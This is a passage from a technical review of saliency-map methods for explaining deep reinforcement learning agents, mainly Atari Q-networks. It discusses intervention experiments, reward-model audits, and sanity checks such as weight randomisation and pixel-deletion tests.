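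The maps also depended on which output was differentiated. For one type of actor-critic agent, the critic's gradients were visible, but the actor's were so small that Rosynski and colleagues had to multiply them by 250 to see anything. This may be because the actor's softmax has almost no slope when the probability of one move is close to 1.

A steadier map is not necessarily a truer one. Because guided backpropagation discards negative signals, its result is no longer the derivative of the Q-value. (Some researchers argue that it mostly traces edges in the image, which Rosynski and colleagues dispute.)

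They also looked for a link between the maps and the agent's moves. Grad-CAM starts from one chosen action, so they expected it to emphasise, for example, the fish that the submarine was about to shoot or avoid. They found no such link and suspect that the averaging in Grad-CAM hides the differences. Another likely reason is that each Q-value includes the value of the state, which is the same for every action and may dominate the map.

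When one of their Q-learning agents was running out of oxygen in Seaquest, the guided map of the value stream marked the oxygen bar, even though the agent had never learned to surface. An empty bar means the game is about to end, so it lowers the expected reward whatever the agent does next. Like the fuel gauge in the car example, the bar can affect the predicted reward without affecting the choice of action.

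### Bugs that the score had hidden

The best evidence that inspection is useful is that it has exposed programming errors. Rosynski and colleagues were building a Q-network with an attention mechanism and separate value and advantage streams. It scored more than 3,000 points in Seaquest, about as many as a similar network with an ordinary attention mechanism, so nothing seemed to be wrong. Then they made guided backpropagation maps of each stream. The advantage stream looked as though it had learned something, but the value stream's gradients were strong and chaotic. They examined that stream and found that they had connected one layer incorrectly and made another mistake where the two streams merge.

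Rosynski and colleagues found a different fault in an actor-critic agent that failed to learn. The gradients from its output to its input were zero. They computed gradients from each layer in turn and found that only the first three layers were learning. The later layers processed their inputs both forwards and backwards in time, and the agent began to learn when the researchers replaced these layers with ordinary memory layers.

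In these cases, the map only had to look unusual enough for the programmers to check a particular part of the network, where they could confirm the fault directly. It could do this without correctly explaining the agent's behaviour. Zero gradients can be found without a map, by printing their size. The wiring errors were probably easier to notice because guided maps of working networks are fairly steady. Plain gradient maps look noisy even when the network works, so chaos would have been harder to notice in them. Rosynski and colleagues do not report how often a strange map was a false alarm.

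Rosynski and colleagues' conclusions about a working agent are harder to confirm. One Seaquest agent stayed at the same depth and shot left or right whenever something appeared. Its maps showed strong gradients on fish at that depth and hardly any on fish elsewhere. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned its behaviour by heart and would hardly be able to react if the fish began to swim along different paths. The agent's habit is visible in an ordinary video. The prediction about new paths is testable, but the maps cannot confirm it, because a fish at another depth may have almost no gradient now and still change the Q-values a great deal once it comes close.

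### Forty-six claims, three experiments

Atrey and colleagues examined how often researchers follow up such interpretations. They started with 90 papers that cite the original descriptions of four kinds of saliency map. Eleven of these used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and together they made 46 claims, all about Atari games:

| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims tested by further experiment |
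|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (Jacobian) | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object masking | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims treat the bright areas as what the agent is focusing on. The 21 gradient claims come from only four papers, and 17 of them are from the paper by Yang and colleagues, so the evidence is narrower than the count suggests. The survey also covers only work published up to 2019, and later researchers may have been more careful.

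The three experiments were simple. In one paper, maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions in the maze, so the researchers placed an extra pellet next to its usual route. The agent went past without eating it. The same researchers turned a formation of spaceships upside down in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. The third experiment concerned a Seaquest agent that seemed not to have learned to surface when its oxygen was low. The researchers ran more games and found that most of its deaths were from suffocation.

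Researchers could have tested many of the gradient claims just as simply. When the agent had 13 cars left to overtake in Enduro, Yang and colleagues saw the highlighting in one of their maps shift from the cars to the counter, and wrote that "the agent celebrates in advance". Changing the digits on the counter would show whether the agent's value estimates depend on them, though no experiment could show that the agent was celebrating.

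A 2015 paper on Freeway, the game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, took a dark area of the gradient map to mean that the agent "correctly ignores" a line of distant cars. But a gradient near zero means only that tiny changes to those pixels have little effect on the network's output. If the network is saturated there, removing the cars altogether could still change the output.

Atrey and colleagues object that many such claims are subjective and that some are impossible to refute. Their example of an irrefutable claim is that the agent "misunderstood" the diver in Seaquest, because it is unclear what observation would count against this. They also warn that people naturally see familiar objects and intentions in a game, so they tend to assume the network represents the same things.

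They recommend that a claim state which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. The claim about the diver might then become that the diver is salient because the network has learned to treat divers and enemies alike, so the agent fires at both. This version can be tested. If it is right, replacing the diver with an enemy in the same place should barely change the Q-value of firing, while removing the diver should lower it. The gradient map can help choose which object to investigate, but testing the explanation requires changing the game.

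## Experiments that change the game and watch the explanation

Atrey and colleagues tested three interpretations of saliency maps by deriving a prediction from each and changing the game to see whether the prediction held. They used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can set the score and the position of every object. They trained their agents with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, so their gradient maps show gradients of the actor's raw action scores rather than of Q-values.

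### From a map to a prediction

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A good way to score is to dig a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and destroys bricks from above. A trained agent's saliency map can be bright around the tunnel, and people often take this to mean that the agent is aiming for it.

Atrey and colleagues turn this into a falsifiable hypothesis that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. An agent that recognises tunnels should also recognise one a few pixels further left. So if a researcher slides the wall sideways, the bright patch should move with the tunnel and stay about as bright, and the agent should aim at the new spot. To compare brightness, they average the map over a box drawn around the object.

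### Moving an object and changing its pixels

Saliency methods change the pixels on the screen but not the game's hidden record of where everything is. ToyBox changes the record, and the game then draws the screen as usual. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept being tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise to the image |
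| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the scene |
| "Fat-hand" | Change | Changes | Changes too | Moving the player somewhere else |

The same change can belong in different rows depending on the claim. For example, mirroring the Breakout wall keeps the tunnel but moves it from the right side to the left.

A small example shows why a gradient over pixels is a poor guide to what happens when an object moves. Imagine a row of five pixels in which a ball lights exactly one, and let

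$$Q=x_1+2x_2+3x_3+4x_4+5x_5$$

With the ball at the third pixel, Q is 3. The gradient is (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), so the saliency map is brightest at the fifth pixel, which is empty. Moving the ball one pixel to the right turns off the third pixel and turns on the fourth, which raises Q by 4 − 3 = 1. The effect of the move is the difference between two entries of the gradient, which a saliency map does not show.

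Differentiating through the game does not solve the problem. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) rebuilds the Atari 2600 console as a program that software can differentiate. In Space Invaders the joystick moves the player's cannon, yet the plain derivative of the screen with respect to the joystick is exactly zero, because the console stores the cannon's column as a whole number and cannot move it by less than one column. When this step is replaced with a smoothed version, the derivative is nonzero, but only on the cannon. The paper studies only the console, with no trained agent playing, but the same obstacle applies to the derivative of a Q-value with respect to the position of any object on the screen. Finding the effect of a real move requires running the network on the screens before and after it.

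### A tunnel on the other side

Atrey and colleagues mirrored the Breakout wall alone, then the wall, ball and paddle together. They also slid the wall sideways. Because the paddle had been on the right, they repeated the slides with the ball and paddle at the far left. Sliding the wall left made the tunnel less salient, and sliding it right made it more salient. The maps of the mirrored scenes also weren't mirror images of the original map. Both results show that the bright patch did not simply follow the tunnel.

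They conclude that the saliency depended heavily on location. This rules out the claim that the agent recognises tunnels wherever they are, but the map may still have been accurate. Breakout is deterministic, so an agent that always plays the same way will keep digging in the same place, and it may have learned about only that part of the screen. An accurate map of such an agent should fade when the tunnel moves. The row of five pixels shows the same effect on a small scale, because the gradient at the ball's pixel is 3 in one position and 4 in the next.

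The experiment compared only maps. Recording where the agent sent the ball would have helped to show whether the agent ignored the moved tunnel or the map failed to mark it.

### False scores in Amidar

In Amidar, the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character, possibly because the agent uses the score to track its progress along its route. This would work because the game is deterministic. To test this explanation, they changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples.

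They then compared each altered game with the original, step by step. If the map tracks whatever drives the agent's behaviour, the steps with the largest change in accumulated reward should also have the largest change in saliency. These are the correlations between the two changes:

| Displayed score | Object masking | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
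| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Frozen at one value | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 |

For gradient maps, the correlation was 0.281 with random scores, 0.286 with a frozen score and 0.261 with a falling one. Even at 0.286, one change accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. All four manipulations changed the agent's reward, typically because the agent died early, while the saliency of the score changed over time much as it did in the original game. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency underdetermines behaviour, meaning that nearly the same map can accompany quite different play.

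(They describe the object-masking correlations as insignificant in all but one case, although their table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Neither version means much, since consecutive steps of a game are not independent.)

Some of the correlation may also come from how they handled deaths. When an agent died, they carried its last reward forward and set its saliency to zero. Its reward and saliency then both fall below those of an original game that is still running, so the two would be correlated even if the saliency map had nothing to do with the agent's play.

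Changing the displayed score changed how the agent played and lowered its reward, so the agent does depend on the score, and the map correctly marked it. The map can stay nearly the same because a gradient can stay constant while the Q-value changes. In the car example, the slope of the Q-value with respect to fuel is 10 whether the tank is full or empty, although the Q-value changes a great deal. The experiment therefore refutes the assumption that an agent whose map looks the same is playing the same way, but it doesn't show that the gradient is inaccurate.

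### Enemies near and far

Atrey and colleagues also had the impression from watching the maps that enemies in Amidar were more salient when close to the player. This would fit an agent that has learned to notice and avoid nearby enemies.

Atrey and colleagues first checked the impression that nearer enemies are more salient, using 1,000 frames of ordinary play and the game's five enemies. In the object-masking maps, two enemies had a clear correlation between distance and saliency, but with opposite signs (0.119 and −0.275). The perturbation maps gave correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, so nearer enemies were somewhat more salient. The correlations in the gradient maps had the same sign but were weaker (−0.055 to −0.145). Atrey and colleagues treat all this as no correlation. That seems too strong for the perturbation maps, though the effect is much smaller than the impression suggested.

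They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away. For object masking, the correlations almost disappeared, ranging from −0.063 to 0.039. For the perturbation maps, the correlations ranged from −0.126 to 0.132, with no consistent direction.

For the gradient maps, every slope, correlation and p-value in the intervention is exactly zero. Atrey and colleagues take this to mean that distance has no effect on gradient saliency, but a regression on varying data would not normally give both a slope and a p-value of zero. The saliency was probably the same in every altered frame, which could happen if the network was saturated at those pixels or the calculation was wrong.

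The experiment measured only saliency, so it doesn't show whether moving the enemies changed the agent's actions. If the agent fled from an enemy that had zero gradient at every distance, the gradient would have left out something important. If the agent didn't react, the zeros would fairly describe an agent that ignores enemies.

### A reward function that counted goals

A gradient map led Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) to a correct hypothesis in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict the reward for a step. Designers train agents on the output of these models when they cannot write down the reward themselves.

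In the simplest game studied by Michaud and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid of 11 by 11 pixels and earns 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The goal is either at the top left or bottom right. The reward model takes the images before and after a step, *s* and *s′*. The game's rule requires both images, because it checks whether the agent in *s′* covers a goal that was visible in *s*. But the gradient of the predicted reward was far larger for the pixels of *s′* than for those of *s*, so the researchers guessed that the model used a shortcut, predicting 0 if a goal is visible in *s′* and 1 if not. This shortcut is always right in the original game, because the agent hides the only goal when it reaches it.

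They tested the guess on transitions they had made by hand:

| Transition | Correct reward | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| There is no goal at all | 0 | Close to 1 |
| The agent reaches one of two goals | 1 | Close to 0 |
| The agent reaches a goal, with many others visible | 1 | A large negative number |

The first two results match the guess, but the third does not. It would have been 0 if the model's output depended only on whether any goal was visible. Instead, the model seems to subtract something for each visible goal.

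The gradient indicated only which of the two images mattered, and the researchers worked out the rest from their knowledge of the game. This was easier than reading a map of Breakout because the grid has 121 pixels, each of which can be a whole object, and the question was a choice between two images. The target was also easier to learn than a Q-value, because the model predicts one step's reward from fixed labels and does not bootstrap.

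Michaud and colleagues then asked whether the flaw mattered. They built a version of the game with both goals present, where the model's output was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise. They trained one set of agents on these outputs and another on the true reward, and the two sets did almost equally well. The model's outputs were wrong, but they were still higher when the agent reached a goal. As with reward shaping, rewards can change a lot while the best behaviour stays the same. The researchers had to imagine a case where the flaw would be disastrous, in which an object deletes all the goals when the agent touches it. The model would reward the agent for going there, but the agent would get no reward in the real game.

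Michaud and colleagues found a similar gap between output and behaviour in Atari games, this time using maps made by blurring. The most salient region was the score display for a Seaquest reward model and the ball for a Breakout one. In Seaquest the score changes in the same frame as the reward, so a model can predict reward from a change in the digits, but in Breakout the score changes one step too late to help. When they removed the score display, the Seaquest model's output became much noisier and the Breakout model's did not change, as the maps suggested.

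The returns of agents trained on these models did not follow the same pattern:

| Game | Reward used in training | Return with score shown | Return with score removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Learned | 712.0 | 540.0 | 24% |
| Seaquest | True | 1746.0 | 934.0 | 47% |
| Breakout | Learned | 141.9 | 90.1 | 37% |
| Breakout | True | 360.3 | 258.5 | 28% |

Agents trained on learned rewards lost more in Breakout than in Seaquest, although only the Seaquest reward model had been disturbed. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the score, so some of the loss does not come from the reward model. Each condition has only one figure, so chance may account for part of the differences.

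Michaud and colleagues call saliency a conservative method, meaning it finds important problems along with many that don't matter. More than three years later, *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) named their study as the closest to its own, which suggests few people had tried such audits in the meantime.

### Recoloured bricks and a lazy opponent

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* provides evidence more directly relevant to Q-values. It compares two kinds of actor-critic agent, A2C and PPO, with two kinds of Q-network, DQN and QR-DQN. QR-DQN estimates the whole distribution of returns, not just the average. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind on Breakout and calculated how much of the saliency fell on each type of object. By the end of training, about 60% of the saliency fell on the bricks for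 the Q-networks, compared with about 20% for the actor-critic agents.

If these percentages reflect what the agents rely on, changing the bricks should hurt the Q-networks more than A2C and PPO. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the Q-networks lost nearly all their reward and the other two lost almost none. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any agent.

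Q-networks and actor-critic agents differ in many ways, so this comparison alone does not link the maps to the damage. The researchers therefore varied only the number of past experiences that a Q-network stores and reuses during training. With a small store, saliency on the bricks fell to about 25%, and DQN agents coped better with the new colours. QR-DQN agents showed less of this effect, so saliency on the bricks cannot be the whole explanation. These results come from three agents per setting.

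The main maps used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the output among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. Plain gradients also gave the bricks a large share in the Q-networks, but the researchers differentiated the last hidden layer, not the Q-value. In a DQN, each Q-value is a weighted sum of that layer's 512 units, and a map that leaves out the weights cannot show which action a brick favours. The percentages also leave out saliency on the background. In the researchers' own version of Pong, the background received more than 60% of the saliency in gradient maps.

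Recolouring a brick is what Atrey and colleagues call a distortion, because the game continues exactly as before. The agents see the screen in grey, so to them the recoloured bricks are lighter or darker than any in training. The drop in reward shows that the Q-networks depend on how the bricks look, but not whether they use the bricks' positions to plan.

The same researchers also tested the behaviour of A2C agents in their version of Pong. They added a second ball, which earned points for some agents and nothing for others, and set up trials in which an agent could reach only one ball. The agents mostly went for the ball with the higher saliency. Swapping the balls' colours did not change this pattern, so brightness alone did not explain it.

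Blüml and colleagues provide a way to change the state of the original Atari games while a Q-network plays them, by overwriting values in the console's memory. In one altered version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stops moving whenever the ball is heading towards the agent. The opponent is still visible and the ball moves normally, but the paddle's height no longer indicates the ball's height.

This is a cleaner test than hiding the opponent, because hiding it also makes the screen look unfamiliar. Delfosse and colleagues tested PPO agents on both versions, and Blüml and colleagues report that performance dropped on both. So the original map correctly marked the opponent's paddle, and the mistake was to assume that the agent used the ball as a human player would.

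Blüml and colleagues measured only scores and did not compute new maps, although their method would make it easy to do both.

### Distractors that resemble the real state

In ordinary play, the opponent's paddle and the ball move together, so it is hard to tell which one a network depends on. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, examined a related problem with a known answer. They added irrelevant numbers to the observations of simulated robots. Some drift on their own, some have statistics like those of real sensor readings, and some track the progress of the episode. None of them responds to the robot's actions, and the task is to find the observations that do.

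One method they tested uses gradients. It trains a network *f* to predict the next observation from the current one and the action, then scores each observation *i* by its average sensitivity to the action:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial a}\right\|_1\right]$$

With 50 distractors, this method had an F1 score between 0.44 and 0.50. F1 combines the share of selected observations that are correct with the share of correct observations that are selected, and a perfect score is 1. About half of the observations the gradient selected were irrelevant. On a robot arm reaching task, an agent trained on the selected observations earned a return of 5, compared with 12 for an agent that received all observations and 925 for one that received exactly the right ones.

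Liu and colleagues' own method intervenes by collecting one set of runs with a simple movement pattern and another with random actions, then testing whether each observation behaves differently in the two sets. Its average F1 was 0.95, and its agent earned 929 on the reaching task.

The paper attributes the gradient's failure to correlation. If a distractor moves together with something the robot controls, the network may learn that the distractor responds to actions too. A further experiment only partly supports this. Adding a hidden signal that influenced both the actions and 12 distractors lowered the gradient method's F1 from 0.563 to 0.457. A method based on mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, fell much further, from 0.919 to 0.403. The gradient method was already doing badly without the hidden signal, so something besides the shared cause must account for most of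 its errors. Noise in the learned slopes and differences in scale between observations are both plausible causes.

This gradient is the derivative of a predicted next state with respect to the action. It is used to find out what the agent can control, so it is not an explanation gradient. A Q-value can properly depend on things the agent cannot control, such as a traffic light. It might even depend on one of these distractors, because if episodes have a fixed length, a number that tracks the progress of an episode helps to predict how much reward is left.

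The analogy holds because training also leaves a Q-network's slopes for individual features undetermined when those features vary together in play. People who use a Q-value's gradient to identify the causes of reward would probably make similar mistakes, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

### Whether the gradient or its reading failed

None of these experiments could show that a gradient is wrong as a derivative, because a derivative describes only the effect of tiny changes, and moving a wall of bricks is a large one. In Breakout and Pong, people had drawn a wrong conclusion from the map about what the agent had learned. The distractor experiment comes closer to showing a failure of the gradient itself, because the method ranked the observations without human interpretation. Even there, the derivative may have correctly described a learned network that was a poor model of the robot.

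The results of changing the game can also be hard to interpret. A legal state may still be one that the agent has never met, especially in a deterministic game, and the agent may then fail simply because the scene is unfamiliar. A change that has no effect is ambiguous too. If an agent can work out the ball's position from either the ball or the opponent's paddle, removing one may make no difference, even though the agent normally uses both.

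A more direct test for a Q-network would compare two numbers. Let *s* be a screen from the game and *s′* the screen that the game draws after a researcher has moved one object. The gradient predicts the first number, and running the network twice gives the second:

$$\nabla_s Q(s,a)\cdot(s'-s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad Q(s',a)-Q(s,a)$$

For the row of five pixels, both are 1 when the ball moves from the third pixel to the fourth. In a deep network they could differ widely, because even a one-pixel move switches some pixels from dark to bright. Repeating the comparison for many objects and screens would show how far to trust the gradient for changes that occur in the game. Making the same comparison for the difference between two actions' Q-values would test the gradient as an explanation of the agent's choice. None of these studies made either comparison.

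## Tests that score explanations against a standard

Nobody has a correct saliency map of a trained agent to compare other maps with, so researchers use indirect standards. They may randomise the network and check that the map changes, cover the pixels the map marks and measure how much worse the agent performs, or try to predict the agent's action from the map. A more recent idea is to test explanation methods on a machine whose workings are fully known.

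### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, replacing the learned weights with random numbers should change the map. They randomised the output layer first, then each layer below it in turn, and compared the map with the original after every step. Their models were image classifiers. They randomised the largest, Inception v3, in 17 blocks.

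A second test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels until it reproduced over 95% of those labels. Such a network has memorised its training images and can only guess on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps did change with shuffled labels, but they still marked most of the digit and would have looked plausible to anyone who didn't know the labels were shuffled.

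The car network shows how guided backpropagation can be insensitive to the weights. For going straight, the signal that reaches the hidden unit *h* is −4. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at a ReLU, so distance gets 0, while fuel, which bypasses the ReLU, gets 10. These scores would be the same if the weight were −1 or −400. Swerving also gets the same scores, although an obstacle affects the Q-values of the two actions quite differently.

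Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of their maps almost at once. But the maps stayed similar to the originals when the signs were ignored, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomised. This happens because both methods multiply by the input, so a pixel with value zero gets a score of zero whatever its gradient. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers and found that the shape of the image dominated the product, especially when most of the image was empty. Many Atari screens are mostly black, so the same problem should arise there.

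*Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes passing the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A map computed from the weights by an arbitrary formula would pass without explaining anything.

Failing the weight test may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains one prominent object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that mark it. The paper therefore used images with more than one object and trained separate networks to recognise different objects. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both marked the object that decided the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. This version of the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

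### The edge-detector dispute

Adebayo and colleagues found that the failing maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

Plain gradients can also trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies a single 3×3 filter across an image, passes the results through ReLUs and sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. Where the image is uniform, the same ones are active around every pixel, so the gradient changes only near an edge.

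For example, a filter might subtract each pixel from the one to its right and pass the result through a ReLU. In a row of six pixels with brightness 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, only the ReLU at the left edge of the bright patch is on. The gradient is −1 on the dark pixel at that edge, +1 on the bright pixel next to it and 0 elsewhere, whether the patch is part of a ball, a brick or a smudge. A DQN's first layers use similar filters, so its gradient maps may outline objects even before training.

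Rosynski and colleagues dispute the claim that guided backpropagation is just an edge detector when applied to game-playing agents. Some of their pictures are evidence against that claim. An edge detector's output depends only on the frame, but their guided maps differed between the value and advantage streams of a single network, and a programming error made only one stream's maps chaotic. They also report that the contrast between positive and negative gradients was stronger in better-trained agents. For a well-trained Breakout agent, the maps marked the paddle only weakly, although its edges are as sharp as any on the screen.

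So the maps depend on the network to some extent, but the pictures can't show how much, because the comparisons are made by eye and some are between agents with different architectures. Randomising the output layer of one agent and recomputing its maps would be a more direct test. Even a map that changed in this test could give the wrong slope for the Q-value, as guided backpropagation does for the car.

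*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a better control. It computes the maps for the same 50 screens throughout training. The edges in those screens never change, so any shift of saliency from one object to another must come from changes in the weights.

### Randomised Q-networks

Huber and colleagues ran the layer-by-layer test on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 screens from each game. They tested five perturbation methods but no gradient methods. Most of the maps depended on the weights about as much as the best gradient maps did in the tests on classifiers.

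The exception was the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps barely depended on the output layer. This is a serious fault, because that layer turns the network's internal features into Q-values for particular actions. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. But the maps depended on the output layer much more when Huber and colleagues recorded the change in only the chosen action's Q-value, instead of in all the Q-values together.

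A short calculation suggests why. Let Δ*h* be the change that a blur causes in the last hidden layer, and let *W* be the matrix of output weights, with one row $w_a$ for each action. The two versions measure

$$\tfrac12\,\|W\,\Delta h\|^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad w_a\cdot\Delta h$$

With random weights and enough actions, the first is roughly proportional to ‖Δ*h*‖², so it mostly measures how strongly the blur disturbs the hidden layer, which does not depend on *W*. The second depends on the direction of a single row of weights. The gradient of one action's Q-value also uses a single row, but a map that summed squared gradients over all the actions could have the same fault as the blurring method.

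The test probably also gave a misleading result for LIME, a method that divides the screen into patches and estimates one score for each. On one of the three similarity measures, LIME seemed hardly to depend on the weights. That measure compares outlines, and the borders of the patches stay in place even when all the scores change.

### Covering and uncovering pixels

A *deletion test* covers pixels from most to least salient and runs the network after each step. If the map is right, the output should fall quickly. An *insertion test* starts from a covered screen and uncovers the most salient pixels first. In this test, the output should rise quickly if the map is right. Researchers plot the output against the share of pixels covered or uncovered, and often use the area under the curve as the score.

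Testing a Q-network requires choosing which output to track. Huber and colleagues ran insertion tests on both the Q-value of the chosen action and that Q-value minus the average over all actions, as an estimate of the advantage. They uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen. The table compares two of the methods they tested with random maps when the hidden pixels are covered in black. Occlusion blacks out one small square at a time and records the drop in the Q-value, while SARFA is designed to highlight features specific to the chosen action.

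| Game | Q-value: occlusion | Q-value: SARFA | Q-value: random map | Advantage: occlusion | Advantage: SARFA | Advantage: random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.97 | 2.13 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

In every game, occlusion did better than SARFA on the Q-value but worse on the advantage. Versions of LIME did better than both in Breakout, and on the Q-value in Space Invaders. In Ms. Pac-Man, the score matters to the value of a state but not to the choice of move. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at marked the score display, while the other methods frequently did.

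The choice of cover matters just as much. When the test covered the screen with random pixels instead of black ones, occlusion scored 0.54 on the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man, worse than a random map at 0.85. Changing the occluding squares to grey raised occlusion's score on the random-pixel test to 2.98, but lowered its score on the black-pixel test from 3.08 to 0.32, again worse than a random map. So the test partly measures whether the explanation method and the test use similar covers. A gradient map uses no cover, so it would be at a disadvantage against a perturbation method whose cover matches the test's.

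Covered screens are also unlike anything the agent has seen. Some of the agents gave a fully covered screen a higher value than the real one, so uncovering the relevant pixels can lower the Q-value. Huber and colleagues had tuned all five methods on insertion tests, trying 4,918 settings, so the scores may overstate how well the methods work.

### A student project that includes plain gradients

*Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Helmboldt, 2022), a master's thesis at the Hamburg University of Applied Sciences, reports deletion tests on two double DQN agents that play Breakout, one averaging 38 points and the other 380. At each step, the program computed a saliency map, deleted a fixed share of the most salient pixels, and let the agent choose its move from what was left. The result for each saliency method is the smallest share that brought the agent's score below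 5% of its usual level. The largest share tested was about 10%.

| Method | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| SmoothGrad | Not reached | Not reached |
| Grad-CAM | Not reached | 2.7% |
| Plain gradient times Grad-CAM | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| LIME, first way of dividing the screen | Not reached | 1.4% |
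| LIME, second way of dividing the screen | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| RISE (random masks) | 1.2% | 1.4% |

The exact ranking is not reliable, because each agent played only one game per method and share of pixels. With some methods the weaker agent's score doubled at times, so the first dip below 5% may be luck. The test also lacks a comparison with deleting random pixels. But the stronger agent's curve for plain gradients was fairly smooth and stayed near or below the threshold from 1.5% of pixels onwards. This is reasonable evidence that the plain gradient, though it looks noisy on the screen, can find pixels that a Q-network depends on.

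Deleting pixels can make a Breakout agent lose fairly easily, though. Deleting the pixels marked by plain gradients removed the ball in many frames, and an agent that can't see the ball will lose however it makes its decisions. Deleting the pixels marked by RISE gave almost the same score, but it removed a patch of bricks and left the ball and paddle visible. So two maps that mark entirely different things can get the same score. Helmboldt concludes that both maps are correct and that the agent uses the bricks as reference points. Alternatively, the agent may have failed because it had never seen a wall with such a hole in it.

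SmoothGrad did badly because it mostly marked the empty space below the bricks, where deleting pixels changes nothing. Helmboldt suspects that the noise SmoothGrad adds creates bright specks where normally only the ball appears, and that the network reacts strongly to them.

### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network to deal with unfamiliar images. They remove the most salient pixels from every training image, train a new network on the altered images, and measure how much accuracy drops. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, a drop suggests that the removed pixels held useful information, not just that the altered images are unfamiliar.

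However, the new network may use information that the old one ignored. For example, a map may correctly mark the ball as what a Pong agent uses. If a researcher removes the ball and retrains, the new agent can follow the opponent's paddle instead and may play nearly as well, so the correct map would get a bad score. The gaps can also reveal the information that was removed, since a gap that always covers the ball shows where the ball is.

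Retraining agents takes a lot of computation because each combination of method and share of pixels needs a full training run. Michaud and colleagues did something similar for a single object by training agents without the score display. These agents earned less reward, which suggests that the display helps agents learn, but doesn't show how much agents trained with the display rely on it.

### Rebuilding the agent's action

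Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether one can recover an agent's move from its attributions. For each feature *i*, such as a food pellet in Pac-Man, they computed its attribution $g_i(s,a)$ to every action and noted the action for which this was largest. They then counted how many features within a distance λ pointed to each action, and took the action with the highest count as the reconstruction:

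$$G_i=\arg\max_a\, g_i(s,a),\qquad \hat a=\arg\max_a\,\big|\{\,i:\ d_i\le\lambda,\ G_i=a\,\}\big|$$

Here $d_i$ is a measure of how far the feature is from the agent. The *agreement* score is the share of frames in which the reconstruction matches the agent's actual choice. These are the scores by method:

| Game and agent | Occlusion | SARFA | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
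|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man on a grid, Q-network | 66% | 52% | 28% | 28% | 30% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-network with attention | 32% | 33% | 27% | 26% | 30% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 40% | 34% | 33% | 38% | 32% |
| Space Invaders | 34% | 35% | 38% | 29% | 27% |
| Breakout | 46% | 34% | 44% | 30% | 38% |

The paper calls all of these agents DQNs, but according to its appendix the last three rows come from A3C, an actor-critic algorithm. The attributions in all the games are for softmax outputs, which worked better than raw outputs.

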